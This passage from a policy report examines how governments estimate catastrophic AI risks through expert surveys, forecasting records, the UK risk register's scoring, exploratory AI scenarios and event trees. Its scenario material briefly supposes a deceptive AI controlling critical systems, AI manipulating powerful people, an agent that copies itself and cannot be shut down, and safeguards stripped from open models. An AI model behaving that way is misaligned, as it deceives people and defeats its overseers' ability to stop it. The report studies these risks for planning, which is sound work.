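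Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this penalty raises estimates of rare disasters, because an unsure forecaster will give a high figure to be safe. They are partly right, but the effect has a limit. If a forecaster thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent, her best report under either rule is the average, 0.505 per cent. That is about half the higher figure and about fifty times the lower one. Her report is honest, but a minister who sees only the average will not learn that she thinks the risk may be negligible. Panels should therefore publish the range behind each expert's figure.

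Some events are too far in the future to wait for the outcome, so the organisers of the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. However, participants may stay close to medians that are already public when evidence is scarce.

### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, whose core team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran the largest such exercise directly about Chaudhari's subject. They asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Under "business as usual", with no new measures specific to AI, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe averaged at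 least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks.

The figure was 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyber-attacks and 12.8 per cent for false information. When the experts considered a world in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the figure fell to 12 per cent for weapons and cyber-attacks and to between 5 and 10 per cent for false information. The team described the precautions in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers, and acknowledges that different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

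"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. These thresholds are much lower than the 10 million deaths or $10 trillion that the RAND team used. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when they realised that some risks already caused more damage than that every year. Even at $100 billion, an expert who added up losses over the whole period could have counted $20 billion a year of AI-assisted crime as "catastrophic", without any single disaster.

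The categories fit a government's questions poorly. "Weapons and cyber-attacks" includes biological weapons and autonomous drones as well as malware, so nobody can extract a figure for cyber-attacks alone. "False information" covers AI systems that mislead people by accident, while deliberate propaganda belongs to another category that also includes surveillance. Critical infrastructure appears only as something the 24 risks might damage, not as a risk of its own.

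The way Saeri and colleagues recruited their experts probably raised the estimates. They wrote to people in their own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, opened a public form for volunteers, and approached others through professional networks. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited directly or by nomination, 163 completed the survey. People who study AI risk and agree to answer three rounds of questions about it are likely to be more worried than those who don't respond. Each expert also rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

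An average can also hide disagreement. If eight experts out of ten say 2 per cent and two say 90 per cent, the average is nearly 20 per cent, a figure that none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that their panel disagreed most sharply about how much probability to give to catastrophe. Their 95 per cent interval for weapons and cyber-attacks, 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, describes how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts. It does not measure how far such experts are from the truth. It also overlaps with the interval for false information, 8.9 to 18.1 per cent, so the ranking of the two risks is uncertain too.

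Combining the 18 figures would be a mistake because the categories overlap. The researchers say that an AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could plausibly count under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities". With a 10 per cent chance for each risk, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent and 10 per cent if all 18 described the same event. The researchers did not ask for a joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

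On the website for MIT's study *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team calls a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established frameworks for governing risk. The paper cites dam-safety guidelines from two US agencies for a similar claim. Dam engineers can inspect the structure whose failure they are estimating, whereas the study's panel produced figures that, in the paper's words, "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, at least sixty times lower than the panel's figure for weapons and cyber-attacks. Definitions explain part of the gap, since one of those tournaments required 800 million deaths, but nobody knows how large that part is.

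The study is good evidence that many specialists take these dangers seriously, and the reasons it published could help an assessor find the disagreements that matter. But using the 21 per cent figure in a cost-benefit calculation would be unwise.

### How well people have forecast AI

In his post for the Foundation for American Innovation, Chaudhari cited a forecast that gave "transformative" AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2055, and a survey of experts that gave human-level machine intelligence the same chance by 2060. He added that the uncertainty was large enough to leave perhaps only a decade or two to prepare. Those dates are still ahead, so nobody can score the forecasts yet. The GAO's doubts in 2019 about AI with broad reasoning abilities now look mistaken, because by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

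The 2022 tournament gives a more systematic record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that had been resolved. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 per cent. It happened in July 2025. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual result an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen cost more than they expected, and far less carbon was captured.

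Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual. But individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a problem for assessing catastrophes, because someone who always predicts that a rare disaster won't happen will score very well until one does. The institute also found almost no link between accuracy on the settled short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so a government can't use that accuracy to decide whose view of catastrophe to trust.

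More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

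The best-known forecast in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, calculated that its measurable parts were coming true at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Forecasters therefore erred in both directions, although these two erred by less than most people who expected slow progress.

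Capability is only part of what an assessor needs to know, however. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on national income or employment by now. People who misjudged the technology by decades could still be right about its consequences, because companies and public services take time to change. So a surprising test score doesn't prove that harm is about to follow. The delay may be shorter for cyber-attacks than for employment, since criminal gangs can adopt a new tool without anyone's approval.

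Outside AI, collective forecasts do well on average. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, reports on a study of about a million settled questions from three prediction markets and Metaculus. Events to which the crowds gave a 30 per cent chance happened about 30 per cent of the time, and forecasts at other probabilities were similarly accurate. The researchers also found consistent errors in some of the most important areas. According to Blizovsky (2026), in *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* ("Study from Tel Aviv University"), the crowds overestimated the probability of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections. Forecasts of AI-assisted attacks by foreign states would fall in areas where crowds have tended to overestimate probabilities.

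Decker (2026) objects in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is a weak test in any case. In sports without draws, a market that gave every team a 50 per cent chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated but would reveal nothing. Similarly, an analyst who gives every city the national average risk of attack may be well calibrated without helping anyone decide which city to protect first. The Brier score is better because it rewards forecasters who can distinguish likelier events from less likely ones.

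Good forecasts have also become cheap. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, which would take a team of superforecasters weeks and cost thousands of dollars. In the latest Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was so small that it could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had won clearly a year earlier. An assessment office could now order forecasts on hundreds of narrow questions, such as how many water utilities will report an intrusion next year. Policy assessments also depend on less ordinary questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another, and researchers are still working out how well AI systems answer these. Neither AI systems nor people have been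 tested on catastrophes, because there is no record of outcomes to score their forecasts against.

A poorly worded question can cause problems even when the panel is good. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. One question asked panellists to predict the panel's own later verdict rather than to estimate how likely something was. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

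### What five quiet years would show

Suppose two analysts disagree about the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack on a country's water supply. One says 1 per cent and the other says 3 per cent. The difference matters, because under ISO 31000's advice the second figure would justify three times the spending. They agree to wait five years, and nothing happens. If the chance is the same every year and one year doesn't affect the next, the probability of five quiet years is

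*0.99⁵ = 95 per cent, if the yearly risk is 1 per cent*

*0.97⁵ = 86 per cent, if the yearly risk is 3 per cent*

Both analysts expected a quiet spell, and one occurred. An observer who initially thought them equally likely to be right should now give the first analyst a 53 per cent chance. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in the first analyst's favour, the observer would need to see about 147 years of quiet, with no change in the technology or the attackers.

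A disaster would be only a little more informative. The chance of at least one attack in five years is about 5 per cent on the first analyst's estimate and 14 per cent on the second's, so after an attack the observer should put the probability that the second analyst is right at about 74 per cent. That is a real shift, but it leaves about one chance in four that the first analyst was right and the country was unlucky.

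Saeri and colleagues' figures are not much easier to test. If the panel is right about weapons and cyber-attacks, there is a 79 per cent chance that no such catastrophe will have happened by September 2030. The absence of a catastrophe from any of the 18 higher-rated risks would be stronger evidence against the panel if the risks were independent, because on its figures the probability of that outcome would then be at most 15 per cent. But the risks overlap, so the experts could reasonably reply that the same piece of luck had prevented several catastrophes at once.

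Counting smaller, more common events can partly make up for the lack of precedent. If analysts follow 500 cities for five years and count every intrusion that interrupts the water supply, even for an hour, a yearly risk of 1 per cent per city predicts about 25 cases and a risk of 3 per cent predicts about 75. Analysts could tell these two rates apart unless a single gang with a single tool had caused most of the cases. They would still have to infer the likelihood of a catastrophe from the frequency of small interruptions. Astronomers can make this kind of inference for asteroids because the same physics governs small and large impacts. But a state that plans to cut off a capital's water in wartime may have nothing in common with the criminals behind the small cases, and it may not appear in the count until it acts.

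An agency that must estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented event can give a range and state what it is based on. It could report, for example, that a serious interruption in a given city has a yearly chance of 1 to 3 per cent, based on counted cases, and that the chance of a national catastrophe is between one in a thousand and one in thirty, based on the judgement of nine named specialists, two of whom think even that range is too narrow. The UK's register of acute risks already uses broad bands of likelihood instead of exact figures. Even with a range that wide, officials could identify some measures that would be worth their cost across the whole range and some that would not be worth it anywhere in the range. For the rest, they would know which disagreement to settle before spending the money.

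## Worst-case scenarios and exploratory scenarios

To estimate the likelihood of a disaster that has never happened, governments first have to describe it. They use two kinds of scenario. A reasonable worst-case scenario describes the worst plausible form of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes, and planners use it to decide how big an emergency plan should be. An exploratory scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and officials compare several to see where a policy would fail.

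Suppose a water company's typical large failure cuts off 20,000 people for a day, while the worst failure its engineers consider plausible cuts off 300,000 people for a week. If each person needs ten litres a day, the company would need 200,000 litres of bottled or tankered water for the typical failure and 21 million for the worst one. If it had stocked only enough for the typical failure, it would run out within two hours of the start of the worst one. To decide how much to stock, its planners need one severe scenario, described in enough detail to calculate how much water people would need.

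A single worst-case scenario in which the water supply fails would be of little use to a minister deciding whether to license AI models. The minister doesn't know how capable the models will be in five years or who will have them, and the scenario doesn't help answer either question.

### How the UK scores its worst cases

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, lists the country's worst cases and is the public version of a classified assessment. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Each risk belongs to one department, whose officials write the scenario with the help of experts and then score it for likelihood and impact.

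Likelihood here means the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards, officials estimate it from data, models and expert judgement. For attacks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, and express the result as a single percentage. Both methods place the risk in one of five bands: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1 per cent, 1 to 5 per cent, 5 to 25 per cent, and above 25 per cent. The bands widen quickly because the risks range from events that nobody expects in a lifetime to events that happen every few years.

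Impact also runs from 1 ("minor") to 5 ("catastrophic"). Officials consider seven kinds of harm: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international order. The most severe consequences drive the overall score, so a risk that kills few people can still rank high if it stops hospitals and banks from working. The RAND team also refused to define a global catastrophe by deaths alone.

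Panels of outside experts from industry, local services, charities and universities then challenge the assessments. An independent chair leads each panel, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The panels look for weak evidence and inconsistent scores, but the department remains responsible for the assessment.

These scores affect how the government plans. The UK government (2025) reported to the Covid-19 public inquiry that, by July 2025, the Cabinet Office had written an internal operational plan for every catastrophic risk, with thresholds for when it should take over the response from the responsible department. Officials also use reasonable worst cases to estimate costs. Two government departments helped KPMG write the hypothetical attack on the British rail network in *Economic impact of a systemic cyber incident rail sector scenario*, which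 estimates the cost to the economy.

### Two years for attacks, five for accidents

The set period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for attacks, because threats from people can change much faster. The Cabinet Office puts both kinds of risk on the same five-point scale to allow "like-for-like comparison", but the different periods undermine that comparison.

Suppose that an attack has a 4 per cent chance of happening within two years. It belongs in the third band. If the rate stays constant, its chance over five years is

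*1 − (1 − 0.04)^(5/2) = 9.7 per cent*

which would put an accident in the fourth band. The same conversion works for every band.

| Score | Chance within the scoring period | Equivalent five-year chance for an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 2.5–12% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 12–51% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 51% |

If officials scored attacks over five years instead of two, an attack with a two-year chance of about 2 to 5 per cent would move from the third band to the fourth, and one with a two-year chance of about 11 to 25 per cent would move from the fourth band to the top. Readers who compare the two kinds of risk on the published chart will therefore tend to underrate attacks.

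The officials would presumably say they look only two years ahead because the rate is not constant. That is a fair reason not to publish a five-year figure for cyber-attacks, but it doesn't explain why they plot a two-year figure beside a five-year one without converting either. Giving a yearly rate next to each score would make the figures comparable without requiring a long forecast.

The bands' labels also cause problems. The UK government's guide labels a 5 to 25 per cent chance "High". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, which reports the new entries' scores, describes the same band as "highly unlikely". Both labels make some sense, since such an event probably won't happen but is more likely than most others in the register. A reader who sees only one label could badly misjudge the likelihood.

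### The entries added in 2026

Several of the new entries bear on Chaudhari's subject.

In the first scenario, a sophisticated attacker breaks into one or more colocation data centres (buildings where many companies keep their servers) and steals or damages what they hold. Recovery takes days to weeks, though some information may take years to restore. A separate entry covers disruption to data infrastructure from other causes.

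In the water scenario, an attacker gets into the systems that control a water company's equipment and installs destructive software. The company can no longer monitor or control its equipment. A large population loses water and sewerage, and full recovery may take months. Infosecurity Magazine gives both this attack and the one on data centres a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and a "moderate" impact, meaning up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

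The "digital resilience failure" entry, which officials wrote after a global IT failure in July 2024, covers an outage that isn't caused by an attack. Such an outage could shut down communications, emergency services, transport, border control and banking at the same time. Officials are so uncertain about it that they put the likelihood anywhere from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent, and the impact from moderate to catastrophic.

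The entry on interference in democracy includes attacks on election systems, threats against candidates or voters, leaks of hacked information and "deterioration of the online information space". It is the register's closest match to misinformation as a catastrophic risk, though it groups propaganda with hacking and intimidation.

A "moderate" risk on the British scale can involve 200 deaths, four times the number in California's definition of a catastrophic risk from AI. The British scale also has to cover pandemics, so smaller disasters are squeezed into its lower levels.

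The water entries also show how much a score depends on how officials define the scenario. In the same edition, they raised an older entry, on the general failure of water infrastructure and loss of drinking water, to "catastrophic" because further analysis had found much worse effects on essential services than they had expected. It is now in the same cell of the chart as a pandemic, while the new cyber-attack on water is two steps lower. The scenarios probably explain the difference, since the attack disables one company and the general failure may extend further. But the lower score would be wrong if an attacker could cause the larger failure, and the public summary gives no reason to rule that out.

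### AI as a risk that worsens other risks

The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, one that does damage gradually, and analyses it separately instead of giving it an entry among these emergencies. At every update, departments must still show how chronic risks such as AI appear in acute events and make them worse. The government notes that AI can automate cyber-attacks, speed them up and allow less skilled people to attempt them. Under the scoring method for attacks, this greater capability means a higher likelihood.

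However, the bands are so wide that a large effect may not change the score. If AI tools quadrupled the two-year chance of the attack on water from 6 per cent to 24 per cent, its score would stay at 4. A rise from 4 per cent to 6 per cent would change the score, although it matters much less. To see how AI has changed a risk, an assessor needs the percentages behind the bands and the department's reasons for changing them.

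In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, the minister responsible, answered on 25 February that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate register of AI risks, which includes loss of control. He didn't say how likely or harmful the department considers loss of control to be.

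The national register is limited to acute events that could occur within two to five years, as Jarvis (2025) explained in *Climate Change*, a written answer about climate tipping points. Planners could write up loss of control as such an event, for example one in which an AI agent copies itself across hospital networks and nobody can shut it down for three days. They could then work out how many ambulances to divert.

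Officials would find it harder to decide whether this is the worst *plausible* version. To exclude "highly unlikely" extremes, they need to know roughly how likely those extremes are, and the forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 differ by a factor of sixty or more. One panel of experts would therefore keep a much worse version that another would exclude. Leaving AI off the emergency list avoids that disagreement, but then nobody has to say publicly what the fire service or the grid operator would have to do in an AI emergency. The government's general preparations would help to some extent, because it plans for consequences that many emergencies share, such as a loss of power.

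### The Covid-19 Inquiry's objection

In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, on how well the country had prepared for a pandemic. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, the Inquiry criticised UK risk assessment for relying too heavily on one scenario, an influenza pandemic. It said planners had concentrated on coping with the disease instead of stopping its spread. They had also paid too little attention to the "domino effect" between connected risks, to long-term risks and their effects on vulnerable people, and to the link between assessing a risk and planning for it. In its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the Inquiry recommended moving away from "single reasonable worst-case scenarios" and assessing a wider range.

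Planning for a single worst case can produce a large plan that is still unsuitable for a different emergency. This could easily happen to a water company. If it has prepared for a huge burst main, it will have tankers, bottled water and repair crews, but its plan will assume that the main stays mended once the crews have fixed it. An attacker who is still inside the control system can wait for the supply to return and cut it off again. The company therefore also needs people who can find the intruder and run the pumps by hand in the meantime, and extra tankers would not make up for a lack of them.

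The UK government accepted part of the criticism. Its plans for a respiratory pandemic had assumed influenza, and the Cabinet Office has since widened the approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. The government also set up the expert panels and promised to review the method from late 2025, to see how officials could give variations and additional scenarios more prominence. It is developing software that shows how risks connect. Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, says departments are now encouraged to identify linked and compound risks at every update.

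The government has also begun to design a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering of a different approach, in which assessors consider how well the country could respond to a broad range of scenarios. The Academy's review of the official method, *Building resilience*, had already recommended using scenarios to explore uncertainty. But the July 2026 guide still defines each risk by one reasonable worst case. The government has added checks and variations to this method but has not replaced it.

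There is a case for keeping a single worst-case scenario. If a county's emergency planners worked from ten versions of a flood, they would get ten different numbers of boats to buy, and someone would still have to choose one. But the chosen version can mislead people who use it for another purpose, as though it described everything that might happen.

### How 32 futures became five

The best-known British exploratory scenarios about AI come from the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and departments. It created the first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025, then published a revised set on 15 June 2026. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how it built both sets.

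More than 70 experts helped with the original set. The team began with five "critical uncertainties", factors that would matter greatly and that nobody could predict with confidence. In brief, these were the capability of AI, who would own and have access to it, its safety, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. For each one the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give

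*2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations*

Many of these combinations make no sense as futures. To remove them, the team used morphological analysis, a method for problems with many parts that nobody can measure. Analysts take each of the 40 pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties and ask whether the two could occur together. If they decide that AI cannot both improve slowly and run most of the economy by 2030, they can remove eight combinations, because the three remaining uncertainties have two possible outcomes each (2 × 2 × 2).

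The team used this process to narrow 32 combinations to 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the most likely, and the team wrote a full story for each of the five.

The 2026 set has six uncertainties because reviewers pointed out that the original mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations, but the office now also scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which gives 15,625. Comparing pairs of scores from different uncertainties takes much less work, since there are only 375 pairs. In practice, four of the five new scenarios were developed from the old ones.

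The scores help readers see how the scenarios differ, but they are too rough to use in calculations. The Slow Burn scenario, for example, gets a 3 for distribution and access in its main description and a 2 in an annex.

### What the scenarios contain

The office sorts the five scenarios by the pace of AI progress. Progress slows in two, continues in two and accelerates sharply in one.

| Scenario | Progress | Cyber-attack | False or synthetic content | Critical systems |
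|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Common, but defences mostly keep up | Fakes distort major events; hostile states use AI agents to persuade voters | Organisations often limit what AI may do |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Attackers are ahead and can automate campaigns that last weeks | AI-generated content causes international incidents | Attacks disrupt infrastructure; rogue AI systems cause outages |
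| Augmented Growth | Continues | AI defences stop most large attacks | Not discussed | Many workers cannot cope when their AI fails |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Serious misuse persists | Not discussed | AI in payments and other infrastructure makes attacks more damaging |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | A small lead could leave a rival state defenceless | AI might manipulate powerful people | A deceptive AI system controls critical systems |

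Slow Burn, one of the two scenarios with the least capable AI, contains the fullest account of misinformation. In it, technical safety is good and AI disappoints investors, but synthetic media still erodes trust in elections. The experts evidently did not think this harm depends on further breakthroughs.

Two scenarios suggest that safer AI does not always make infrastructure safer. In Transformation Economy, AI generally behaves as intended, so companies trust it and connect it to payment systems and other essential services, which makes a successful attack more damaging. In Augmented Growth, people lose the skills they would need during a failure.

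Each scenario concentrates on the issues its writers found most pressing, so a gap in the table does not necessarily mean that an issue is irrelevant to that scenario. The Government Office for Science warns that a point raised in one scenario may apply to all of them.

A government could use these scenarios to test a plan that relies on AI developers refusing requests for attack code. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users, and the models that anyone can download are about 18 months behind, so refusals would stop many attackers from getting the best help. The plan fails in Open Frontier, because the downloadable models are nearly as good as the best and users can easily remove the safeguards. It is also irrelevant to the main danger in Take-Off, which comes from the AI system itself. A worst-case scenario for the water supply would not have shown these differences.

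The office recommends two other exercises. In "backcasting", officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. They can also add a shock to a scenario, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone expected to work.

### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

The Government Office for Science excluded estimates of likelihood from its project. It sees scenarios as a tool for deep uncertainty, where people do not know even the range of possible outcomes and more data or calculation would not resolve the uncertainty. That view is too sweeping, because the evidence on forecasting showed that forecasters can say something useful about many parts of a scenario, such as the price of AI or the rate of reported intrusions.

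Two features of the design give better reasons for not assigning probabilities to the scenarios. First, the scenarios leave out any action by the UK government, so that departments can use them to test such actions. Any probability would therefore apply to a world in which the government does nothing until 2030, which no official expects. Second, the scenarios overlap. The office expects the real future to combine parts of several, or to begin as one and turn into another. The probabilities of the five scenarios would therefore not add up to 100 per cent, and a reader who saw that "Take-Off" had a 15 per cent probability would not know what would have to happen for that to be right.

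### How quickly the scenarios aged

By 2026 much of the original 2023 set of scenarios was out of date. The office renamed "AI Disappoints" Slow Burn, because AI was by then unlikely to disappoint altogether. Even the lowest capability score now means systems substantially better than those of 2026. "AI Wild West", in which models are cheap and widely shared, became Open Frontier and now represents a slowdown rather than steady progress. The office merged two frightening scenarios into Take-Off and cut the safety score from 4 to 1. It also added Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities, and rewrote all the evidence.

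METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a software task can be before a model fails half the time. According to the measurements the office cites, this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. An annex to the same document still mentions a doubling every seven months, which would have raised the length to only about 40 minutes.

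The new set of scenarios may not last much longer. In both of its slow futures, AI in 2030 is still "limited at producing novel insights". Yet by September 2026, three months after publication, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers, and AI may remain weaker at questions of strategy or policy. But a department that chose Slow Burn as its cautious option in December 2026 would be planning for AI that was, in at least one respect, less capable than the AI it could already use.

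Worst-case scenarios also become outdated, though some of their inputs, such as how much water a person drinks, do not change with new AI models. Exploratory scenarios about a fast-moving technology probably need revision every year, and the easiest way to do that is to keep the structure and replace the evidence, as the office did.

### Fitting the scenarios to one sector

Scenarios about the whole economy give little detail about particular infrastructure, such as pumps. The Government Office for Science expects each department to write its own scenarios, and describes how the Department of Health and Social Care did so. Officials there assumed that AI capability would be high, instead of treating it as uncertain, because they wanted to know how the health system would use and govern AI. They chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each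 one further into the future. They then asked the same questions about each scenario, covering matters such as staff, patients and inequality. Interviews with clinicians, regulators, AI companies and others helped them check whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing.

A team studying water could follow the same steps, but it would be unwise to choose the same three scenarios, because they leave out Open Frontier, the only scenario in which attackers generally have the advantage over defenders. The scenarios to leave out depend on the harm being assessed, and an assessor should explain each omission, as the GAO's handbook advises for anything left out of a study.

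By contrast, the resilience check run by TAB, the German parliament's assessment office, starts from a threat to one infrastructure system and considers AI only if it matters to that system. People who run the system take part, so an engineer can object immediately that a scenario is physically impossible. Members of parliament choose the theme, which gives them a reason to read the result. But each check covers only one theme, so a failure of one AI supplier that hit water, banks and hospitals on the same day could go unexamined even if each study was good. The British scenarios give every department the same future to plan for.

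### Whether vivid stories mislead

Some people distrust scenarios because a good story seems more probable than it is. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people that year. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates because a specific cause made the flood easier to believe, even though any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America.

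A full AI scenario contains far more detail than that. If a forecaster were 80 per cent sure how each of the six uncertainties would turn out, and they were independent, the chance of getting all six right would be

*0.8⁶ = 26 per cent*

With 50 per cent confidence in each of a scenario's six parts, the probability of the complete scenario would be 1.6 per cent if the parts were independent. In reality the uncertainties are connected, so the probability would be somewhat higher, but the complete scenario would still be less likely than most of its parts. It may seem more likely than that to a minister who has just read a long account of a deceptive AI system in charge of critical systems.

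Readers who resist the vivid story may make a different mistake and treat all five scenarios as equally likely. The fact that two of the five involve a slowdown does not mean there is a 40 per cent chance that AI progress will slow, because the experts chose the scenarios for their variety. If they had kept one more slowdown scenario, making six in total, the share would have risen to 50 per cent without any new evidence.

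Defenders of scenarios can answer that a scenario can test a policy without being assigned a probability. An engineer can check whether a bridge design survives a heavy lorry in a high wind without first asking how often the two coincide. If a policy fails in Open Frontier, officials have learned something true about the policy, however unlikely that future is. Vividness also helps, because people who can picture a failure are more likely to notice what would cause it.

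Scenarios without probabilities are enough when officials are only looking for weaknesses. Once officials have to pay for repairs, they need to know which weakness matters most, and without probabilities they end up choosing based on whichever scenario made the strongest impression. Similarly, an engineer would want to know how often a heavy lorry and a strong wind coincide before paying for a stronger bridge.

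Officials could assign probabilities to parts of a scenario without assigning one to the whole. One part suited to this is the gap between the best models and those that anyone can download. The Government Office for Science puts it at about three months today. The gap narrows in the Open Frontier scenario and widens to about 18 months in Transformation Economy, and it largely determines whether a policy of relying on developers' refusals works. A panel could forecast the gap for 2030, and officials could later check the forecast against the actual gap. If the panel gave a 70 per cent chance that the gap would stay below six months, officials would have good reason to prepare for attackers with first-rate tools, however likely they thought the rest of the scenario was.

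Weighting scenarios by likelihood does not by itself prevent this kind of error. The register gives every worst case a likelihood, but the Inquiry still found that planners had relied too heavily on influenza. They had estimated the likelihood of an influenza pandemic but had no plan for a different disease.

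## Causal models that run from hazard to harm

A causal model sets out the steps from a hazard (a possible source of harm) to the harm itself, usually with an estimate for each step. An emergency planner can use a worst-case scenario without knowing these steps, but anyone who wants to prevent the disaster needs them. Nobody has data on how often attackers with AI cut off a city's water, but there is evidence on some of the individual steps. For example, security companies count attempted intrusions, and professional testers know how often they get past a utility's defences.

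*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats a dangerous AI capability as a source of risk rather than a measure of it. A high score on a hacking test therefore belongs at the start of a causal model.

### A worked event tree

An event tree begins with a single event, here an attempted intrusion, and branches wherever a defence may hold or fail. Analysts specify the order of the steps and a probability for each branch, and the tree then yields a list of possible outcomes with a frequency for each.

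All the figures in this example are invented. Attackers make 200 attempts a year on the 20 water companies in a region. Five per cent of the attempts gain entry to a company's office network, 10 per cent of those reach the system that controls the pumps, and 2 per cent of those cause a long outage. AI then doubles both the number of attempts and the share that gain entry.

| Stage | Per year without AI | Per year with AI |
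|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 400 |
| Entries to an office network | 10 | 40 |
| Intrusions that reach a control system | 1 | 4 |
| Long outages | 0.02 | 0.08 |

AI raises the region's expected rate of long outages from one every 50 years to one every 12 or 13 years, even though it hasn't changed what attackers can do once they reach the pumps.

An analyst could check part of the tree. Over five years without AI, it predicts about 50 entries and five intrusions into control systems, which the companies could count. It predicts only 0.1 outages, too few to test the last step.

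So far, the tree treats the companies as separate. With AI, each has a 0.4 per cent chance of a long outage in a given year, and the chance that five or more have one in the same year is about one in 66 million. If all 20 use the same remote-access software with the same flaw, an attack that works on one works on all. Each company's chance is still 0.4 per cent and the regional average is still 0.08 outages a year, but the outages now come 20 at a time, about once in 250 years, so the chance of five or more in one year rises to one in 250.

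The chance of any outage in a given year has fallen from 7.7 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A region with a shared flaw would therefore usually have the better safety record, but when an outage did occur, it would need water tankers for 20 companies' customers at once.

### Fault trees and bow-ties

To build a fault tree, analysts choose an unwanted "top event" and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. They join the failures with AND gates, where every failure must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough.

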